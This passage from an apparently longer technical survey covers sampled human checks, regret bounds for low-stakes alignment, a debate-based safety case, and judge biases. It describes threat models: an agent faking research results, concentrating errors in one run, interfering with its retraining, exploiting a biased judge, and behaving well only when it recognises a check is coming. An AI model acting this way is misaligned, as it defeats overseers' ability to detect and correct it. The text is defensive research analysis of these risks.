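Many of the bounds above have constants too large to show how many checks a real system needs. Five studies from 2026 measure this by replaying tasks in which a stored label or a program supplies the right answer whenever the learner requests a check. Four use language models and one uses an image classifier. All five compare targeted checks with random or evenly spread ones at the same budget.

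### Choosing a model from few labels

Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, study how to answer a stream of prompts with the best of several language models. Their method, Online LLM Picker, runs Hedge with importance weighting and treats each model as an expert. For every prompt, it collects all the models' answers, treats each answer in turn as correct, and calculates the variance of the models' losses under their current weights. The probability of a check is the largest of these variances multiplied by the entropy of the weights. The entropy is 1 if all models have equal weight and 0 if one model has all of it.

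Suppose two models give completely different answers. With equal weights, the variance is 0.25 and the entropy is 1 bit, so the learner checks with probability 0.25 × 1, or 25%. With weights of 90% and 10%, the variance is 0.09 and the entropy is 0.47 bits, so the probability is 4.2%. A floor that falls over time can raise this figure. If all the answers are identical, the probability is zero.

Turrin and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with 5 to 54 models each and averaged the results over 500 random streams. On nine datasets, the loss was one minus ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording an answer shares with the reference answer. The table shows the regret on six of the ten.

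| Dataset | Share of prompts checked | Online LLM Picker | Random | Uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 9% | 8.8 | 29.6 | 21.7 | 28.9 |
| Calculus | 13% | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Arithmetic | 17% | 3.7 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 40% | 3.1 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 6.1 |
| Long-form answers | 50% | 5.4 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Grammar correction | 60% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

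Random checking had far lower regret than its worst-case bound. On SQuAD, with seven models, 5,000 prompts and 450 checks, the bound is 465, and the measured regret was about 30. Online LLM Picker had lower regret than random checking on all ten datasets, by 3% to 73%.

Simpler targeted rules were unreliable. The uncertainty rule, which checks more often when the entropy of the models' average differences is high, did worse than random checking on five of the ten datasets. The disagreement rule stayed within about 20% of random checking on every dataset. This is probably because both rules count differences between all the models equally, including those that did poorly in earlier checks.

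Online LLM Picker needed 15% to 83% fewer labels than random checking to pick the best model in all 500 runs. For grammar correction, it still had to check 74% of the prompts because the top models' scores are only about 0.1 percentage points apart, a difference that hardly affects the regret. When any model within 2.5% of the best was acceptable, the method saved no labels over the best competing rule on five of the datasets, and on two of those it needed at least 20% more.

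The experiments have several limitations. ROUGE-L can give a high score to an answer that repeats the reference except for one crucial word. The prompts were independent draws, so the best model did not change partway through. The researchers also scaled each rule's check probabilities until it used the intended number of labels on average, whereas an operator would have to choose the scale before seeing the stream. Finally, every model has to answer every prompt, which means 54 answers per prompt on the largest dataset.

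### When a review changes the decision

An uncertain output is worth reviewing only if the review could change the decision based on it. Suppose a false alarm does five times as much harm as a missed disease, so a hospital should act only if the probability of disease is above 5/6, or about 83%. If a classifier's estimate is 50% and a radiologist's opinion could raise it to 80% at most, the hospital wouldn't act with or without the review, even though the radiologist has information the classifier lacks.

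Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, rank cases by what they call boundary regret, the expected loss from keeping the classifier's decision after hearing the reviewer. They prove that this equals the value of consulting the reviewer. To estimate it in advance, they predict the reviewer's response, how it would change the probability of disease, and whether a different action would then be better.

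The rule was tested on chest X-rays read by five radiologists for five conditions, not on language-model outputs. For each radiologist, the majority verdict of the other four counted as the truth. The table shows the gain per 1,000 cases over using the classifier alone. One unit of gain is the value of a correct decision when both kinds of error are equally harmful.

| Harm of errors | Rule | 5% reviewed | 10% | 20% | 50% |
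|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Boundary regret | 46 | 88 | 164 | 333 |
| Equal | Classifier uncertainty | 40 | 74 | 144 | 280 |
| Equal | Random | 18 | 39 | 76 | 202 |
| Missed disease five times worse | Boundary regret | 51 | 100 | 191 | 411 |
| Missed disease five times worse | Classifier uncertainty | 43 | 77 | 149 | 296 |
| Missed disease five times worse | Random | 31 | 53 | 109 | 266 |

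When a missed disease and a false alarm are equally harmful, reviewing the most uncertain cases works well because the decision changes at a probability of 1/2, where the classifier is also least certain. If a missed disease is five times worse than a false alarm, the decision changes at 1/6, and many of the most uncertain cases are no longer close to the threshold. Reviewing the cases closest to 1/6 then does almost as well as boundary regret at every budget. If a false alarm is five times worse, no practical rule gains more than about 3 units per 1,000 cases, and reviewing the most uncertain cases gains nothing.

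The classifier was weak, so reviews might be less valuable elsewhere. With equal harms, randomly reviewing 50 cases in 1,000 produced 18 more correct decisions. The rule also used earlier readings to learn how each radiologist responds, and those readings don't count towards the review budget.

### Checks during training

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) studies checks that provide the reward for training. An outcome check, priced at 1, reveals whether the final decision was right. An audit, priced at 0.1, reveals one hidden fact behind the decision.

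In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, read 16 lines of a sensor log and answered yes or no. The right answer depended on one to three hidden events, each of which matched a particular line 90% of the time. With two events, the answer depended on whether they agreed, so neither line alone helped predict it. An outcome check therefore cannot show which individual line matters, but an audit identifies one directly.

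In Wang's task, a learner's success depended more on what its checks revealed than on how many it made. Wang compared two learners with the same total budget, each in ten randomly generated versions of the task. With two events, one learner checked 15% of outcomes, while the other checked 10% and audited both events in 25% of the episodes. The learner with audits came within 0.05 of the best possible success rate in eight versions, compared with two for the learner without them. With three events, the counts were eight and zero. A learner that checked every outcome came that close in none of its five versions with two or three events.

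Audits did not help everywhere:

- With one hidden event, the two learners tied in nine of the ten versions.
- In a simulated grid where the agent also had to find the clues, the advantage was not statistically significant. When the agent could also buy audits while acting and both learners had the same cap on total spending, the learner without audits had the lower typical regret (0.11 against 0.20).
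- When the language model could buy an audit before answering, none of the trained models did so in the final tests.
- Audits without any outcome checks left the agents in the simulated corridors and grids no better than guessing, because nothing told them which decision the events called for.

The tasks also favour audits, since Wang designed them around the kind of hidden structure that makes outcomes hard to learn from.

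A second experiment tested outcome checks alone. The same small model learned arithmetic from prompts that included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. A free but flawed reward score partly rewarded copying the suggestion. Trained on this score alone, the model reached 32% accuracy, barely above the 30% it would get by always copying. Replacing the score with the true outcome in the 5% of cases that were checked also gave 32%, because the score still rewarded copying in the other 95%.

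The remedy was to use the flawed score as a forecast and correct it by importance weighting, as in Mitra and Gopalan's method:

$$\text{reward} = \text{score} + \frac{\text{truth} - \text{score}}{q}$$

The second term applies only to checked answers, and q is the probability of the check. The table compares random checks with checks aimed at answers where the score was likely to be most wrong. Average accuracy over training corresponds more closely to cumulative loss.

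| Checks | Final accuracy | Average accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, random | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| 5%, targeted | 98.2% | 94.2% |
| 20%, random | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| 20%, targeted | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 98.2% | 96.7% |

Targeting the checks made no clear difference. Each row had only three runs, and at 5% the targeted runs' average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Using the forecast helped more, since random 5% checks without it gave an average accuracy of 90.1%. But building the score took 4,096 labels, over three times the roughly 1,300 checks during training at the 5% rate. A program graded the answers, so the checks contained no human error.

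Targeting the checks also did not help Wang choose among nine saved versions of each model. With 64 checks, concentrating on the leading candidates gave a regret of 0.032, compared with 0.028 for spreading the checks evenly.

### Estimating an error rate

An operator who wants to know how often a system is wrong needs different checks from one who wants to reduce its errors. Online LLM Picker never checks a prompt on which all the models give identical answers, because errors they all share don't affect regret. An error rate estimated from its checks would miss those errors.

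The earlier example with a million predictions, in which 40% of the 10,000 uncertain ones and 1% of the confident ones were wrong, shows how far apart the goals can be. Suppose reviewers can check and correct 10,000 predictions before release:

| Rule | Checks on uncertain predictions | Errors prevented | Standard error of the estimated 13,900 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only uncertain predictions | 10,000 | 4,000 | No valid estimate |
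| Check at random | 100 | 139 | About 1,100 |
| Best rule for estimation | 474 | 285 | About 1,030 |

The best rule for estimation checks each prediction with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its label. The standard deviation is 0.49 for an uncertain prediction and 0.10 for a confident one, so the rule checks uncertain predictions about five times as often. Confident predictions still get 95% of the checks because there are 99 times as many of them. The rule gives the same precision as random checking with about 12% fewer checks, but it prevents only a fourteenth as many errors as checking only uncertain predictions.

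*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle. Cheap language-model judges score every item, and the method predicts the human label from their scores. It then corrects the predictions with the human labels it collects, weighted according to the probability of collecting them. Its confidence intervals are "anytime-valid", so the operator can check the results continually and stop once the interval is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee under such a stopping rule.

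If σ is the standard deviation of the human label given the judges' scores and other available information, checking in proportion to σ instead of at random lowers the variance of the estimate by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\sigma)}{q}$$

as long as no check probability reaches its upper or lower limit. The gain is therefore zero if all labels are equally hard to predict.

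Gao and colleagues tested the method at a check rate of 20%. One task was to estimate how often a language model agreed with human preferences in Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of answers. The method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval of width 0.10, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. The method needed 483 labels, compared with 566, for the political leaning of news articles, and 616, compared with 742, for the share of headlines containing misinformation.

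These savings of 15% to 21% come from both better estimation and better targeting. Gao and colleagues measured the two effects separately only on synthetic data. Targeted checks needed 10.4% fewer labels than random ones at a width of 0.06 when the estimation method was held fixed. Their estimation method needed 36.4% fewer labels than a standard one at a width of 0.07 when checks were random. Checking where the judges were uncertain was about as good as checking at random, and checking where they disagreed was much worse. The judges' scores were little help in identifying which human labels were close to coin flips.

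All the real streams were random draws from datasets people had already labelled, and the theory assumes these labels are free of noise and the population doesn't change.

In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) divide a label budget among many questions instead of choosing individual items. Their data come from a 68-question survey in which GPT-4.1-mini predicted each respondent's answers from a profile. The goal is to estimate the average human answer to every question as accurately as possible at the end. They contrast this with ordinary bandit problems, where the goal is a high cumulative reward.

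Let A be the variance in a question's human answers that remains after the best use of the model's predictions. If all questions are equally important and cost the same to label, the best number of labels for each question is proportional to √A. Since A is unknown, the learner starts with three labels per question and updates its estimate of A as more arrive. It gives the next label to the question with the largest A/n², after adding an allowance for uncertainty about A, where n is the number of labels the question already has.

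On the survey, this method matched the accuracy of an even split with at most 4.5% fewer labels. Even a learner that knew every A could have saved only about 9%, because an even split's expected error was about 10% above the optimum. The largest A was ten times the smallest, but their square roots differed by a factor of only about three. On synthetic data with greater differences between questions, the saving reached 22.7%.

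Inconsistency in people's answers also limits how much better predictions can help here. When respondents answered the same questions a second time, their agreement with their earlier answers averaged 82%, and the model's agreement with the second answers averaged 76%. This experiment also replayed existing data, drawing answers repeatedly from the completed survey.

### How much targeting saves

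The studies measure success in different units, but each compares targeted checks with random or evenly spread ones:

| Study | Goal | Budget | Effect of targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turrin and colleagues | Low regret when choosing a model | 9% to 64% of prompts | 3% to 73% less regret |
| Shah and colleagues | Better decisions after review | 5% to 50% of cases | 1.6 to 2.5 times the gain with equal harms, almost no gain if false alarms are five times worse |
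| Wang | High accuracy during training | 5% or 20% of answers | No clear difference |
| Gao and colleagues | A narrow interval for an average | 20% of items | 10.4% fewer labels (synthetic data) |
| Ye and colleagues | Accurate averages for 68 questions | Up to 4,000 labels | Up to 4.5% fewer labels |

A good rule saves the most checks on tasks where many labels can't affect the decision, because it can skip those cases. For example, a label doesn't help to choose a model if all the models gave the same answer, or to make a diagnosis if no verdict would change the treatment.

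Almost every label is useful for estimating an average, and labels vary less in usefulness than answers do in their risk of error. The best rule for estimation checks an answer with a 50% chance of being wrong only five times as often as one with a 1% chance, even though it is fifty times as likely to be wrong. Random checking is therefore close to the best rule unless the labels differ greatly in how hard they are to predict.

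## Low-stakes alignment when only a sample of decisions is checked

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2021 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed working first on a simpler version, in which any small number of decisions has little effect. An operator can then keep retraining the system on the decisions that come up. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before much damage accumulates. The operator doesn't have to foresee every situation, as long as they can judge the decisions correctly when they occur.

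The total harm from low-stakes decisions can still be very large. Christiano's example is a world whose safeguards make every big change slow. AI systems could ruin it in thousands of small steps if nobody understood what the systems were doing.

Christiano's goal is a regret bound relative to an aligned model. After T decisions, the total utility should be within order ρk√T of what the aligned model would have achieved. Here ρ is the largest difference in utility between two possible outputs for one decision, and k is the retraining delay, so data from round t can first affect the decision in round t + k. If ρ = 1 and k = 1,000, the bound for a million decisions is a million, which is the most utility those decisions could lose. With k = 10, the bound is 10,000, or 1% of that maximum.

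### From long-term consequences to single decisions

Decisions have consequences that reach far beyond the round in which the system makes them. Christiano deals with this through the choice of utility function. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs y in round t and an aligned model makes every later decision. Write $y_t$ for the system's output and $y^*_t$ for the aligned model's. For k = 1, the argument then goes as follows:

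1. After the system outputs $y_t$, the definition hands control to the aligned model, whose next output is $y^*_{t+1}$. Therefore $U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1})$.
2. A fully aligned run is worth $U_1(y^*_1)$ and the actual run is worth $U_T(y_T)$. Because of step 1, the difference between them splits into one term per round:

$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\right]$$

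3. Each term is at most ρ and concerns only one decision. If the operator trains the system with $U_t$ as its reward, the sum is the ordinary regret of an online learner.
4. If the loss is convex and the aligned model stays fixed, stochastic gradient descent has regret of order ρ√T. This is the standard training method, which moves a model's parameters a small step after each example in the direction that lowers the loss.

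Nobody can calculate $U_t$ exactly, because some consequences take years to appear. Christiano therefore claims only that the system does as well as the aligned model according to the best available estimate of those consequences.

Step 4 is a bigger gap. Training on a convex loss can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest point, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Christiano replied that failing to find the best parameters hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparator is the best model that training can find. Any workable alignment method also requires an argument that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that is nearly enough for the regret bound. He added that the experiments known at the time broadly fitted the theory. These arguments make the bound plausible but don't prove it, so the gap remains open. The 2025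 research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that learning theory guarantees near-optimal training only for convex problems.

### Training on one decision in a hundred

Christiano's argument assumes a training signal for every decision. Suppose instead that the operator checks each decision with probability q and divides the signal from each check by q. Let $w_t$ be the model's parameters in round t and $g_t$ the gradient of its loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In a checked round, the operator moves the parameters by $-\eta g_t/q$, and in other rounds it leaves them alone. (If a step leads outside the allowed range, the operator moves the parameters to the nearest point inside it.)

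Write $\hat g_t$ for the signal, which is $g_t/q$ or zero. For any fixed comparator u, one step changes the squared distance from u as follows:

$$\|w_{t+1}-u\|^2 \;\le\; \|w_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\,\hat g_t\cdot(w_t-u) + \eta^2\|\hat g_t\|^2$$

The average of $\hat g_t$ is $g_t$, and convexity guarantees that the excess loss in the round is at most $g_t\cdot(w_t-u)$. If no gradient is longer than G, the average of $\|\hat g_t\|^2$ is at most G²/q. Let D be the largest distance between two allowed settings of the parameters. Adding up all rounds gives

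$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2q}$$

With the best η, the bound is DG√(T/q). Two models' losses can differ by at most DG in any round, so DG corresponds to ρ and the bound becomes ρ√(T/q).

Take ρ = 1 and k = 1, and suppose the operator wants an average loss of at most 0.01 per decision compared with the aligned model:

| Share of decisions checked | Decisions needed | Checks needed | Bound on total harm by then |
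|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

As in label-efficient prediction, the average depends on the number of checks. But when only 1% of decisions are checked, those 10,000 checks are spread over a million decisions, so the bound on total harm is 100 times as large as it is for 10,000 decisions that are all checked. If the number of decisions were the same in both cases, the bound would be only ten times as large.

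If the operator retrains only after every k decisions, the same calculation gives

$$\rho\sqrt{T\left(k - 1 + \tfrac{1}{q}\right)}$$

For convex losses, this bound is better than the sampled bound multiplied by k, which Christiano's target would suggest. Sampling works like extra delay. At a check rate of q, a kind of error continues for about 1/q decisions before a check catches it, and then until the next retraining. At a 1% check rate, retraining after every 100 decisions instead of after each one raises the bound by only about 41%. The low-stakes condition likewise requires that the harm the system can do in about k + 1/q decisions be small, and when checks are rare, 1/q may be much larger than k.

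The derivation also assumes that reviewers supply the right answer, which reveals the gradient. If they only grade the model's answer, the task becomes a bandit problem and the bound grows.

### A safety case built on a regret bound

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies Christiano's argument to systems whose work people can't easily judge. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for, say, 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the operators reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

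The operators train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, a judge picks the winner, and the winner gets the reward. The hope is that a false answer is hard to defend against an equally capable opponent. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could gain much by playing differently.
2. At such a point, the system is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases.
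3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim relies on online training. Every answer and action of the agent goes through a debate, and the operators retrain the system every k steps. The finished paper gets a stricter test, in which a version of the model trained to check papers debates it n times. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

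Buhl and colleagues mention in a footnote that a version of their argument could use a regret bound of order

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T$$

The second term covers errors that debate doesn't correct, and it grows in proportion to T. With ρk = 1 and ε′ = 0.1%, both terms are 1,000 after a million decisions, and after that the second is larger. If the operators debated only a random share q of the decisions, the first term would become ρk√(T/q). With k = 1, the two terms are then equal after 1/ε′² checks, which is 10,000 for ε′ = 1%. After that, checking a larger share can at most halve the bound, because only a better judge can reduce the second term.

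For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, and argue that successful sabotage takes more errors than the agent can make in one run. This argument needs a limit on errors that holds in every run, which an average error rate doesn't provide. Suppose each run consists of 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, so a run contains ten errors on average. Over 1,000 runs, that average allows 10,000 errors, and a system that could choose when to make them could put them all into a single run. UK AISI's agenda acknowledges that learning theory usually treats such failures as random, while an advanced model might control them strategically.

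In the online discussion of the version UK AISI posted, a co-author agreed with a critic that the fourth claim is the weakest. The agent might persuade people to drop the safeguards, or interfere with its own retraining. Another critic objected to the first claim, which requires evidence that the debaters aren't holding back winning strategies. The critic argued that getting such evidence in the worst case is almost as hard as alignment itself. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and say the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

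### Where the human labels enter

A model, S, judges these debates by simulating human judgement, H. Scarce human labels are needed to train S and to measure two kinds of systematic error, the difference between S and H and the difference between H and the truth. The same author suggested in the discussion that operators could also train S online.

Operators could do this by sending a random share q of debates to people. They could also use the people's verdicts to correct the agent's reward directly. With Wang's formula for a flawed reward score, the reward is S's verdict, plus (H − S)/q in the debates that a person also judges. If verdicts are 0 or 1 and S disagrees with people in a share e of debates, the mean square of the reward is at most 1 + e/q, compared with 1/q if the operators ignore S. For e = 5% and q = 1%, these bounds are 6 and 100. Over a million decisions with ρk = 1, the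 regret bound would be about 2,450 instead of 10,000, ignoring the extra noise from having only grades.

S needs those labels throughout training, because training the agent changes the debates that S has to judge. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model with low error on its data can still lead to a policy with large regret, mainly because optimization shifts the distribution. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a remedy that pauses training while an expert comments on some of the outputs, updates the reward model with those comments, and then resumes training. In the experiments, a strong language model stood in for the human expert. Reward models that received only the expert's scores were much less robust than those that also received the written comments.

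Operators can also save human effort within each check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. One debater writes down every step of a calculation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge looks only at that step. For a calculation with about a million logical operations, 23 bits are enough. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited ability and a judge who never misreads a step, so it bounds how much the judge has to read but gives little evidence of how reliable a person's verdicts would be.

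### More checks can't correct a biased judge

As in partial monitoring, a judge's systematic errors can mislead the learner no matter how often the judge checks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The judge checked every answer, voting eight times on each. Without debate, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With an opponent criticizing each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the true answers. Debate worked only when critiques had a length limit. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every time by writing more.

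Human judges have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and pick the culprit. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated early impressions. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The experimenters kept only debates in which the style also swayed at least one language model, so jargon that hasn't been selected this way might have less effect. But training would select similarly, because it reinforces whatever wins.

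*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debates about unfamiliar scientific topics raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on questions with two possible answers. The verdicts were still wrong 42% of the time. If the errors were random and equally common for both answers, the operator could correct for them by making about 43 times as many checks, or 430,000 instead of 10,000. But they probably aren't random, since people's earlier beliefs about a topic influence their answers. The safety case relies on model judges, for which the results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a change just short of statistical significance.

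*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes a way to predict when debate will help. On programming and logic tasks, a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of only summarizing them. An operator could check for both conditions before deployment, although five pairs are weak evidence for a general rule.

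These tests all have known answers, which alignment research often lacks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when tasks lack known answers, training for human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Three of the four people who wrote the safety case also worked on this paper. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about changes between training and deployment, partly because online learning reduces those changes.

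### Checks that the model can't foresee

Dividing by q gives the right training signal only if the chance of a check doesn't depend on anything the model can detect beforehand. Suppose checked requests carry a recognizable mark, such as an unusual header. A model that behaves well only when it sees the mark passes every check. At a check rate of 1%, it can make 990,000 bad decisions in a million without any training signal against them.

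Partial clues about which decisions will be checked also do harm. Suppose reviewers check 1% of decisions overall, but the model can recognize half of its decisions as ones they check only 0.1% of the time. If the operator still divides by 1%, the training signal for those decisions is a tenth of what it should be. The operator can correct this if it knows the true rates, but not for decisions that reviewers never check.

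The safest method is to draw the random number after the output is final, on a machine that the model can't reach, so the model has nothing to detect when it produces the output. This requires complete records of all decisions, checked or not, that the model can't alter. In the debate safety case, every answer goes through a debate, so the concern applies to the sample that people judge. If the agent could tell which debates a person would see, it could argue honestly in those and exploit the simulated judge in the rest.

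Even unpredictable checks can't prevent the first errors. At a 1% check rate, there is a 1% chance that a new kind of error occurs more than 450 times before a check finds it. If one such error could be irreversible, the operator needs the methods in which the learner asks a mentor before acting.

### When the right behaviour changes

The bound ρ√(T/q) compares the system with one fixed model. It still holds for new questions if a single model could answer both the old and the new ones well. But facts and rules change, and the best model may change with them. Christiano noted that the argument needs a comparison with an aligned model that changes over time, and expected similar methods to provide bounds for that case.

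For convex losses, the derivation above needs only one extra term. Let s be the total distance that the best parameters move during the game, divided by D, so s = 1 means a move from one end of the allowed range to the other. The bound becomes

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{(1+2s)\,T}{q}}$$

If s stays fixed as T grows, the average loss still goes to zero. If the best model keeps moving at a speed of v per decision, then s = vT, and the bound on the average loss levels off at ρ√(2v/q). Accumulating more checks at the same rate q doesn't lower this limit. With one full move per million decisions and ρ = 1, the bound settles at 1.4% if the operator checks 1% of decisions. To lower it to 1%, the operator would have to check 2% of decisions, or 20,000 per million, for as long as the system runs.

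The operator also has to keep the learning rate η from shrinking towards zero, or the model will stop adapting. The best η depends on v, which nobody knows in advance, but random checks help reveal sudden changes. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, checking a random 1% of the next 100,000 decisions will find about 20 errors instead of 10, with a standard deviation of about four.
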